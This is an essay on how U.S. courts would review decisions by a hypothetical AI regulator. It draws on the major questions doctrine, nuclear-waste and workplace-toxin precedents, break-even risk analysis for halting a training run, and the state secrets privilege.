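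The case against the doctrine starts from Kagan's point at the *Loper Bright* argument that Congress knowingly leaves gaps when it cannot see ahead. In the earlier major questions cases, she objected that the Court was using the doctrine to cancel delegations Congress had made. Barrett asked a similar question about Gorsuch's version in 2026: if the Constitution allows Congress to give a power away, "who are we to get in the way?" Sokol's *The Significance of a Judicial Power to Identify Major Questions* (2024) described the doctrine as a growth of judicial power that national security scholars had neglected. Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) treats the doctrine as part of a wider effort by the Court to move decisions to institutions the public can understand and hold responsible. Caputo agrees that accountability has eroded, but thinks the Court is weakening expert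 government just as advanced AI creates more need for it.

How much harm the doctrine does depends on how fast Congress can act. After *Brown & Williamson*, Congress took nine years to give the FDA power over tobacco, even though the dangers of smoking were well known. An AI regulator that discovered a new kind of danger not named in any statute might have to wait for Congress.

The objection is much weaker against a well-drafted new law, because Congress can name the powers it already expects an authority to need and add a standard for emergencies with a short time limit. It matters mainly while no such law exists, as in 2026. Without one, a president who fears a dangerous system may turn to export controls or another national security law, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. The major questions doctrine may not apply to those laws, and the export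 control statute is also exempt from the APA's ordinary review. The doctrine could therefore push control of AI towards the statutes that give courts the least power to review it.

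## How have courts reviewed nuclear safety decisions?

If Congress clearly defines an AI authority's powers, a developer that challenges a decision will mostly have to attack the evidence behind it. Courts have heard such disputes about nuclear power for more than fifty years, in a field where accidents could be catastrophic, the science is uncertain and some of the facts are secret. They have rarely rejected a regulator's scientific conclusion, but they have ruled against regulators that departed from a statute's wording, failed to consider part of the problem or refused to do what Congress had told them to.

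### Should judges study the science?

The argument over how to review technical decisions was sharpest in a case about leaded petrol. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, because it thought exhaust fumes were adding to the lead in people's blood. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, struck the rule down after finding "clear errors of judgment" in the EPA's reading of the science. The full court upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The majority and the dissent both examined the studies in detail. The majority even considered an industry scientist's measurements of lead in the faeces of eight children, and agreed with the EPA that they proved little about children in general.

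Chief Judge David Bazelon voted for the EPA but thought judges should not review the scientific evidence, because review by "technically illiterate judges is dangerously unreliable". He wanted courts to make agencies decide through a process open enough for scientists and the public to catch errors. Judge Harold Leventhal, who also voted for the EPA, favored restraint but replied that Bazelon's approach would mean no review of substance at all. In his view, courts had let Congress delegate so much power only because judges would check that agencies used it rationally. He pointed out that judges learn enough technology to decide patent cases, and that reviewing an agency demands less of them.

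Bazelon had some evidence that judges could not reliably assess the science, since nine of them had read the same studies and split almost evenly. Leventhal thought the panel's members understood the science well enough but erred by demanding more certainty than it could give.

### Vermont Yankee and the limits on procedure

Later that year Bazelon applied his view to nuclear waste. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing work has since passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had to weigh a reactor's environmental effects before licensing it. To avoid arguing about waste in every case, it held one proceeding and wrote a rule with fixed figures for the effects of making fuel and disposing of it. It published the staff study behind the figures, took written comments from more than 40 people and organisations, and held a two-day hearing at which officials could question the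 speakers. It did not let opponents cross-examine its experts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued.

Bazelon, writing for the court, found that these procedures had not tested the evidence properly. He overturned the part of the rule on waste and sent back the operating licence of the Vermont Yankee reactor. Other judges had been adding procedural requirements for several years, creating "hybrid rulemaking" with "only a little help from Congress", as *Procedures in Addition to Notice and the Opportunity for Comment* (1976) put it.

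The U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978) ended the practice. All seven participating justices held that the APA generally sets the most procedure a court may demand, though an agency may choose to add more. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that if judges could decide afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies could not predict the result and would protect themselves by holding something like a trial over each rule. He also doubted that more procedure necessarily produces a better record. But the Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the record supported the rule, so judges could still conduct Leventhal's kind of review.

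The same decision covered two reactors planned for Midland, Michigan. Seven years after the company applied for a construction permit, the lower court had sent the permit back to the agency, partly because an expert committee's report mentioned "other problems" without explaining them to lay readers. Rehnquist wrote that this bordered on the Kafkaesque. He said Congress had chosen "to at least try nuclear energy", and judges should not reopen that choice while claiming to review an agency. Under the same principle, a judge could not overturn a lawful AGI licence because they thought AGI too dangerous to build, or lift a lawful suspension because they thought the statute too cautious.

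Under *Vermont Yankee*, a developer probably could not demand cross-examination before an AI authority adopts a computing threshold. The case is less decisive for an order by the hypothetical Frontier AI Commission to halt one training run, because Rehnquist noted that due process may require extra procedures when a decision exceptionally affects a very small number of people on individual grounds. An order that cost one company $5 billion would fit that description closely, although an emergency might justify holding the hearing after the halt.

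### The assumption that nothing would leak

The NRC kept revising its waste rule, and the final version, issued in 1979, required licensing boards to assume that buried waste would never escape. The agency expected the waste to go several hundred metres down in beds of salt. It admitted that water might get in after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, but its staff modelled the flow of contaminated water and found the consequences insignificant. A lawyer defending the rule told the U.S. Supreme Court that even the most exposed person would receive roughly as much radiation from that water as from the natural background.

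A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit had struck down the rule. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) recounts that Judge Bazelon faulted the NRC for keeping the uncertainties from the boards that decided on individual reactors. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling too, by eight votes to none, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983).

Justice O'Connor gave three reasons for accepting the NRC's assumption that the sealed repository would not leak. First, the NRC was using it only to weigh costs and benefits in licensing, and would choose a site and a technology separately. Second, the assumption was one entry in a table that overstated other leaks by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. Third, the NRC was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where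 a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

Government lawyers like to quote that last phrase, but it is easy to read too much into it. Nobody had seriously challenged the NRC's judgement that the waste would probably stay where it was. The parties disputed whether individual licensing boards could consider the remaining uncertainty. The NRC had also disclosed that uncertainty and explained why it thought it was small. Two of its commissioners disliked the assumption, though they stressed how limited its purpose was.

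The Frontier AI Commission could cite the phrase too, but O'Connor's other reasons would help it less. It could hardly call the purpose of its catastrophe prediction limited, because that prediction would be the entire basis for halting the run. Overestimates reassured O'Connor because she was answering people who feared that the NRC had understated a danger, but a developer challenging the Commission would be complaining about overestimates.

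### Yucca Mountain: expert advice and a deadline

Judges were much less deferential when Congress had specified whose scientific findings an agency must follow. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to set radiation standards for a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, that were "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy advised applying the limit until the time of peak risk, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group that welcomed the later ruling. The Las Vegas Sun's *Yucca court ruling set to take effect* reported that this might be 300,000 years away. In 2001 the EPA set a limit of 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years.

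In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit vacated the 10,000-year period. The judges compared the rule with the Academy's report and found that the two did not match, so they did not have to work out how long buried waste stays dangerous. They rejected every other challenge to the EPA's rule, as well as Nevada's constitutional attack on the choice of site. In Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain*, the Energy Secretary said he was pleased that the site had survived, while Nevada's attorney general said that the project was "stopped in its tracks". The EPA replaced the standard four years later with *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), which extended the limits to a million years.

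Congress could use the same wording for AI, by requiring an authority's thresholds to be consistent with the findings of a named scientific body. A judge with no technical training could then enforce that requirement. However, the Academy was advising on rock, which changes slowly, and its recommendation was definite enough to compare with a rule. A panel on AI might disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and its report could be out of date by the time an authority had turned it into a regulation. Congress would have to require new advice every year or so and say what happens when the experts disagree.

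In *In re Aiken County*, a court ordered the NRC to act on the licence application for the same repository. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act gave the NRC at most four years to approve or reject the application, which the Energy Department submitted in June 2008. The NRC stopped its review, citing its budget, although Congress had appropriated at least $11.1 million for the work, according to Cane. South Carolina and Washington, which were storing nuclear waste with nowhere to send it, were among those who sued.

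The judges were cautious about ordering the NRC to resume work. A panel indicated in 2011 that an order would probably be justified, but in August 2012 the court paused the case so that Congress could clarify the funding, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. A year later, in the D.C. Circuit's *In re Aiken County* (2013), then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote for a divided panel that ordered the NRC to resume, though the court could not supply the money to finish the work. Courts reserve such an order, called mandamus, for "transparent violations of a clear duty to act". *Yucca Mountain Litigation Saga Update* (Epifani, McBride and Gutherz, 2013) quotes the majority's finding that the NRC was "simply flouting the law". In December, Aiken County (2013) and other petitioners were back before the court.

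Court-ordered deadlines can also do harm, as the petrol case showed. A court had given the EPA 30 days to decide whether to regulate lead, and Judge MacKinnon, in dissent, blamed that order for the flawed rule that followed. Bazelon suspected that the order was also why the EPA's record was disorganized.

### Waste with nowhere to go

Without a repository, reactors kept their used fuel on site. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit told the NRC to consider whether a permanent solution would be ready in time, and the NRC responded with a general finding that it could rely on in every licensing case. In its 2010 update, the NRC expected a repository to be available "when necessary" and treated storage at a reactor as safe for 60 years after the plant's life, according to Midpage's case summary *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The earlier rule had allowed 30 years, according to Legal Newsline's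 *D.C. Circuit sides with state AGs over nuclear storage rule*.

Several states sued, and the D.C. Circuit (2012) vacated the finding. The court held that the NRC had failed to assess the environmental effects of never building a repository, an outcome that looked increasingly likely, and had not properly examined the dangers of storing fuel for the longer period. This ruling came closest of these to rejecting a technical conclusion, but the court did not find that the storage was unsafe.

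In August 2012 the NRC suspended final decisions on reactor licences that depended on the finding (National Law Review, *Nuclear Regulator Announces Temporary Suspension of Licensing Decisions*, 2012). It then carried out a full environmental study, and in 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld the new analysis. The study assumed that somebody would replace the storage casks every hundred years and that institutions would look after the waste indefinitely. The judges accepted both assumptions as reasonable predictions, according to Midpage. This suggests that an agency can make very bold predictions as long as it states them and analyses the alternatives.

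A challenge like the one in 2012 would be harder to win now. It rested on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which governs agencies' environmental studies. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court later called for courts to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases.

### Terrorism and closed hearings

When the NRC considered a storage facility for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, it also refused to examine the effects of a terrorist attack, which it called too "remote and speculative". A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, challenged the refusal. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the NRC could not dismiss all terrorist threats as a matter of law.

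The NRC had also argued that security prevented it from following the usual environmental procedures. Judge Thomas replied that NEPA has no "national defense" exception. He wrote that the public might have no right to see the NRC's analysis of possible attacks, but that this did not explain why the NRC refused to let the public contribute its own information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Review of Terrorist Threat to Reactor Ordered*.

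The NRC then wrote a supplementary study. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit refused the group's request for a closed hearing where it could see the sensitive material behind the study, and rejected its challenge to the study itself. The group had forced the NRC to examine the risk but could not check the evidence behind the agency's answer. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), by contrast, the Navy had already considered terrorism at its San Diego site, and the same court accepted its conclusion that the effects would not be significant.

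In 2009, the Third Circuit disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's 2006 ruling. It held, in a case about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, that relicensing a reactor does not "cause" the effects of an attack on it. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) found that reasoning troubling because the court had not considered the purposes of NEPA. The NRC settled on studying terrorism only where the Ninth Circuit's ruling bound it. Congress could avoid similar regional differences for AI by sending all challenges to one court, as the FRONTIER Act would for suspension orders.

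An AGI authority would exist partly to prevent terrorists from using AI, so it could hardly dismiss the whole subject as speculative. The precedent's treatment of secrecy is more useful for the hypothetical Commission. If the Commission halted a run because of classified tests, it might lawfully withhold those tests from the developer, but it would have a weak excuse for refusing to look at the developer's own results. The analogy is imperfect because Thomas was applying NEPA, and an AI statute might not include a comparable duty to hear from outsiders.

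### Who may challenge a licence?

In 2021 the NRC licensed a private company to store used fuel in West Texas for 40 years. Texas sent comments but never applied to join the proceeding. Fasken Land & Minerals, a local business, applied, but the NRC turned it down. Texas and Fasken both sued, arguing that no law allowed private storage away from a reactor. The Fifth Circuit held that anyone harmed could challenge an agency that acted outside its powers, and ruled that the NRC had no authority to issue the licence, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

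In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Kavanaugh, by now a justice, wrote for the majority that only a "party" can seek review of a licensing decision, and that under the Atomic Energy Act only the applicant and those who successfully intervene are parties. The majority also commented favourably on the NRC's power to license such sites. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that these comments are not binding and that the three dissenting justices thought the NRC had no such power.

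An AI statute that copied this arrangement would let the authority decide, at least initially, who could later sue it over a licence. A rejected outsider can usually ask a court to review the rejection, but the court then considers whether the agency applied its admission rules properly and may never consider the project's safety. The rule is sensible because it makes objectors raise their evidence while the agency can still act on it. For AI, it would work better if the statute also gave states, and perhaps independent safety researchers, a right to intervene.

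### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Most challengers in these cases wanted stricter regulation or a decision on where to put the waste. When courts deferred to the NRC, its licensing decisions stood and the industry benefited. An AI authority would face many suits from companies that wanted less regulation, and the same deference would hurt the AI industry. None of the cases above involved an operator whose plant the NRC had ordered to close, so they do not show how closely judges would examine such an order.

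Nuclear regulators also had better evidence than an AI authority would have. The NRC could calculate how water moves through rock and how fast radioactive material decays. Scientists have no comparable way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe from an AI model's test score. This would help the authority in court, because a judge would find it harder to show that it was wrong. But O'Connor deferred to predictions within an agency's "area of special expertise", and a new authority might know less about a model than the company that built it. The authority's claim to deference would depend on having the staff and access to run its own tests.

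Design changes are a bigger problem for general rules than for individual orders. The NRC could write one table for the whole industry because light-water reactors produce similar waste. The dispute over that table ran from 1974 to 1983, and AI developers would have replaced their models many times in nine years. *Vermont Yankee* offers an authority some protection, because Rehnquist judged the Midland permit by what officials knew when they granted it. A court could therefore uphold a threshold that was reasonable when the authority adopted it but useless by the time of the ruling. Requiring the authority to re-examine each threshold every year would help, and *Aiken County* suggests that courts would enforce that requirement if Congress set a clear deadline and provided the money.

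Bazelon's approach may suit AI better than it suited reactors, because letting outside scientists look for mistakes is more valuable when evidence is thin. *Vermont Yankee* bars courts from imposing that approach, but Congress could require the authority to publish its test methods, let developers and independent laboratories question them, and answer their main criticisms before a threshold takes effect. Judges could then enforce each of those steps.

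## Must an agency put a number on a risk before acting?

American law has no general rule that an agency must quantify a risk before it acts. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), a case about media ownership, the Supreme Court held that the APA does not require agencies to commission statistical studies. A duty to quantify usually comes from the agency's own statute, and courts have found quite different duties in similar wording. The hypothetical Frontier AI Commission may suspend systems that pose an "unreasonable risk". Courts have read that phrase as calling for a comparison of costs and benefits, so a developer would ask for the figures.

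### The benzene case

Benzene, an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless somebody proves otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could afford. There was little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. In a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers, three had died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 0.2, but Dow's researchers did not treat this as proof because the three had probably handled other carcinogens. OSHA expected the new limit to require $266 million of investment and to reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

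In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected OSHA's new benzene limit. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He added that the test was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, but OSHA later adopted one in a thousand over a working life as its usual benchmark.

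Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. OSHA could meet that burden even if leukaemia was very unlikely, as long as the risk was probably large enough to matter. On this reasoning the Commission would not have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

OSHA could perhaps have won with the industry's own figures. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of death of roughly 1 in 2,000 per worker, not far from Stevens' second illustration. But OSHA rejected the estimate, maintained that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely, and never found that the risk was significant.

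The significant-risk test can leave people unprotected when evidence is scarce. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the Labor Secretary applied it to dust in cottonseed oil mills and found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would reduce. Every medical expert in that proceeding had recommended medical surveillance of the workers.

### Cotton dust

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and the evidence of harm was much stronger. About 1 in 12 cotton mill workers had the most disabling form. OSHA found that 13 per cent of workers in yarn manufacturing would still get some form of the disease under its new limit, compared with 25 per cent under the limit the industry proposed. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost $656.5 million. The industry argued that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between this cost and the benefits.

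In *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to do a cost-benefit analysis. The statute told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and Justice Brennan read "feasible" as "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every other consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. He noted that Congress uses specific language when it wants a cost-benefit analysis.

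The cotton industry had also challenged OSHA's cost estimate after refusing to give the agency more of its own data. Brennan held that OSHA had acted reasonably in relying on the best evidence it could get. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer withholds its test results and then complains that the Commission relied on guesswork, a court should reject the complaint.

### Asbestos at up to $106 million a life

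The statute closest to the Commission's is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let the EPA restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk" but required it to use the "least burdensome" adequate measure. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as it did future costs. The expected cost was $450 million to $800 million, or between $2 million and $5 million a life.

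In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned the EPA's asbestos ban after examining it product by product. Banning asbestos shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million for each life saved, and banning asbestos pipe $43 million to $76 million. The EPA had counted only the lives saved in the first 13 years and argued that the unquantified benefit of saving lives after that justified the cost. Judge Smith accepted that unquantified benefits can tip a close case, but he would not let an agency use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost.

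The EPA's figures were much better for the brake ban, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, at a comparatively low cost per life. Smith was tempted to uphold the ban but rejected it because the EPA had not studied whether cars with replacement brakes would crash more often or whether the substitute fibres caused cancer. The EPA had also never calculated what labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. He wrote that an agency bears a heavier burden when it bans a product than when it regulates it.

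According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA went decades without using this power to ban another chemical already on the market, and the reasons were long disputed. Some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the statute's cost-benefit requirement. In 2016 Congress removed the words "least burdensome" and told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use. A drafter who wants to keep costs out of the Commission's first question could copy the 2016 wording.

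### Losing on the agency's own figures

Two later agencies lost in court despite producing plenty of figures. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an independent agency, adopted a rule that made companies include some shareholders' board candidates in their voting materials. Its statute required it to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, and it published more than 75 pages of analysis. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. S.E.C* (2011). According to Posner (2011), the challengers complained, among other things, that the SEC had used a study predicting election contests at 15 per cent of companies to show the rule's benefits, but a lower figure to calculate its costs. The court agreed that the SEC had framed costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit vacates SEC Proxy Access Rule* (2011)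 by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the winning parties.

The EPA lost *Michigan v. EPA* for ignoring cost. To comply with an executive order, it had nevertheless published a cost-benefit analysis of its limits on mercury from power plants. The analysis put the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the measurable benefits of cutting mercury and similar pollutants at $4 million to $6 million, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Environmental Law Leading Case*. Justice Scalia wrote that it was not "even rational" to impose billions in costs for a few dollars in benefits, according to Faegre Drinker (2015). Counting the other pollution the filters would catch raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* notes that the Court neither forbade the EPA to count those benefits nor prescribed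 a type of analysis.

### Acting before the harm

The best precedent for precaution is *Ethyl Corp v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1976 case about leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the challengers wanted proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could assess the risk and, if it was significant, act before anyone was hurt. The majority reasoned that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. It also accepted that regulators must sometimes decide on "little or no evidence at all".

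*Ethyl* and the benzene decision applied similar standards despite their different outcomes. Both required a significant risk. In the benzene decision, Stevens also gave agencies leeway at the frontiers of science and let them err on the side of overprotection if reputable scientists supported their assumptions. OSHA erred by relying on a presumption instead of finding a significant risk, while the EPA had examined the studies and explained its concern.

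*Ethyl* protects an agency less than it once did, though. The judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", which *Loper Bright* no longer allows. *Precautionary Controls* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976) found the "entire gamut of judicial responses" to precaution in the opinions. Scientists could also measure lead in children's blood, whereas an AI catastrophe would have no early victims to examine. European courts start from a formal precautionary principle, which American law lacks.

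### The break-even calculation

An agency that cannot estimate a probability can still work out how large it would have to be. In break-even analysis, the agency calculates the smallest reduction in the chance of harm that would justify the cost of acting:

smallest cut in probability = cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm

US agencies value deaths using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million, so a catastrophe that killed a million people would count as a loss of $13.7 trillion. The Commission's halt costs the developer $5 billion. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by about 0.036 percentage points, or 1 in 2,740 ($5 billion divided by $13.7 trillion).

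| Deaths in the catastrophe | Value of the harm | Smallest cut that justifies a $5 billion halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $137 billion | 3.6 percentage points (1 in 27) |
| 100,000 | $1.37 trillion | 0.36 percentage points (1 in 274) |
| 1 million | $13.7 trillion | 0.036 percentage points (1 in 2,740) |

The result is the difference between the probability of disaster without the halt and with it. If the halt would remove only a tenth of the danger, the probability without the halt has to be ten times the result, or about 1 in 274 for a million deaths.

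The benzene illustrations are hard to apply to these numbers because they describe the risk to one exposed person. If a catastrophe that would kill a million Americans has a 1 in 2,740 chance of happening, each American's risk is about 1 in 930,000. That is much nearer to a trivial risk than to one in a thousand, although the expected number of deaths is 365. A developer could use this to argue that the risk is insignificant. Congress could prevent that argument by telling the Commission to consider the total harm to the public.

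### What the developer would attack

The harm estimate is the easiest to challenge. The Commission would have to explain why it assumed a million deaths rather than 10,000, since the smaller number makes the required cut a hundred times larger. A test that shows a model can help with one step of making a virus does not show how many people would die.

The probability is harder to defend because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. The Commission could answer that it needs only good reasons to think the reduction in probability exceeds the break-even point, which is easier to show than an exact figure.

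The effect of the halt is probably the weakest part of the Commission's case. A six-month halt reduces the danger only if something improves in the meantime, such as the developer's safeguards. If a rival trains a similar system during those months, the chance of catastrophe may barely change. It could even rise if the rival is more careless, the same problem as with the asbestos substitutes that the EPA failed to study. The Commission should therefore estimate what competitors are likely to do during the halt.

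The developer would also look for an inconsistency like the one in *Business Roundtable*. If the Commission assumes that the system will be extremely capable when it estimates the danger, it should assume the same when it estimates the medical research or other benefits that the halt delays. These lost benefits could far exceed $5 billion. However, part of the $5 billion is probably business that would go to rivals, which is a loss to the developer but not to the country.

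### Evidence for the probabilities

Surveys of experts come closest to providing the numbers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. Most of the experts had not expected models to pass that test before 2030, but one had already passed it when the Institute published the survey.

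These estimates put the increase in risk at 1.2 percentage points a year, or 0.6 over a six-month halt. The break-even point for 100,000 deaths is 0.36 points, so the halt would be worth its cost if the developer's system accounted for at least about 60 per cent of the increase. That share is plausible if no other model has such skills, but not if several do. The 1.5 per cent is a median of guesses by people who had just misjudged how quickly AI would improve, so a court should not treat it as a measurement.

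Experts disagree far more about the worst outcomes. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. A court would not necessarily rule against the Commission because of this disagreement, since substantial evidence can support either of two conflicting conclusions. The Commission could rely on the higher estimate if it explained why it found the experts more persuasive.

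Capability tests are more solid evidence but prove less. On a virology test published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The result is repeatable, and a judge can understand it. But the test does not measure how many people want to start an epidemic, or whether the model's advice would enable them to do the practical work.

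A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long required them. A safety case for an AI model would seldom include a probability of catastrophe, but requiring a safety case could shift the burden of proof to the developer. Stevens observed in the benzene case that Congress sometimes makes a company prove that its substance is safe. If the Commission's statute required a convincing safety case before training, the Commission could refuse permission because of gaps in the argument, without estimating a probability itself. This is another reason to prefer licences to suspension orders.

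### Should the law require numbers?

Calculations expose assumptions that a phrase like "unacceptable danger" hides, and they make favouritism easier to detect. If the Commission stopped one company's run over a 1 in 2,700 risk but let a friend of the president proceed with a riskier one, anyone comparing the two records would see the difference. An old review of 15 major analyses, reposted by EPA (2018), found that they cost $685,000 on average, about 0.1 per cent of the minimum five-year cost of a major rule. It also found that supposedly simpler tests, such as health thresholds and technical feasibility, often gave no clear answer.

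The main objection is that a duty to quantify favours whatever is easy to count. A developer's losses appear in its accounts, but nobody can observe the frequency of an unprecedented disaster. In the mercury case, the benefits that the EPA could measure directly were tiny compared with a cost it could calculate to the nearest hundred million. Numbers can also make action too easy to justify. At $13.7 million a life, preventing the death of eight billion people would justify the halt even if it cut the risk by only 1 in 22 million, a reduction almost any official could claim.

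A duty to publish a break-even analysis would avoid the worst of both problems. The Commission would have to state how large a cut in risk would justify the halt, explain why it thinks the halt would achieve that cut, and compare cheaper options. It would not have to produce a point estimate that it does not believe. A judge with *Business Roundtable* in mind might still ask for more, so Congress should specify in the statute that this analysis is enough. For extinction-level claims, the Commission should also have to show evidence that the danger is real, so that the size of the possible harm cannot make up for a lack of evidence.

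### White House review

Presidents have required cost-benefit analysis of major rules since 1981. Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, agencies send significant rules to a White House office for review and analyse the costs and benefits of any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more. The order exempted independent agencies from that review until February 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which ended the exemption except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. After *Slaughter*, a president can enforce the change by dismissing commissioners who refuse to cooperate.

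The White House's guidance on regulatory analysis is Circular A-4, a 2003 document that President Trump ordered reinstated in January 2025 in place of a 2023 revision. It recommends break-even analysis when an agency cannot quantify important benefits, and calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule's annual effects reach $1 billion.

White House review under the 1993 executive order covers rules, so it would apply to a computing threshold for licences but not to an order halting one company's training run. Developers cannot sue to enforce the review requirement, since the executive order creates no rights against the government, but they can use the resulting analysis to challenge a rule. The EPA produced its mercury analysis only because an executive order required it, and the figures became the most memorable part of the case against the rule.

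## Can a court review a decision that rests on secret evidence?

A developer challenging the hypothetical Frontier AI Commission's estimate of danger would start with the test results behind it, some of which are classified. A court can still hear the case, but the value of its review depends on whether the government keeps the classified results out of the lawsuit altogether or shows them to the judge but not to the developer's side.

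### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set the test for it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian observers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to let him check whether the report contained secrets. When the Air Force refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three.

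Chief Justice Vinson described a procedure that courts still follow.

1. The head of the department that controls the information claims the privilege formally, after considering the matter personally. A private company can neither claim the privilege nor waive it.
2. The judge asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. If the circumstances show such a danger, the judge should not insist on reading the document.
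3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge probes the claim. The widows' need looked slight, because the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members.
4. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even the most compelling need cannot overcome the privilege.

The last step is harsher than it sounds, because the judge may need only a sworn statement from the department that wants to withhold the document.

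The widows settled for 75 per cent of the original award. In 2000 a daughter of one of the dead men discovered that the government had declassified its accident reports, and ordered a copy. The reports mentioned secret equipment without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the crash, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which campaigns against official secrecy. The families sued again, alleging that Air Force officials had deceived the Supreme Court. The Third Circuit rejected the claim in *Herring v. United States* (2005), because one could reasonably read the Air Force's statement as covering the workings of the B-29 itself. The judges also noted that the accident report named the squadron and the altitude the mission required, and that nobody could now say what a Soviet spy would have found useful.

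They may have been right about the spy, but a judge who read the report in 1950 could have removed the squadron and the altitude and given the widows the rest. Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar, argues in a book described by the Federation of American Scientists that the justices could have ordered a judge to read the report privately.

### When the secret ends the lawsuit

The mildest outcome is that the court excludes the evidence and the case continues without it, as in *Reynolds*. Courts dismiss a suit if the plaintiff cannot prove a claim without the secret, if the defendant would lose a valid defence without it, or if secret and public facts are so entangled that any trial would risk disclosure.

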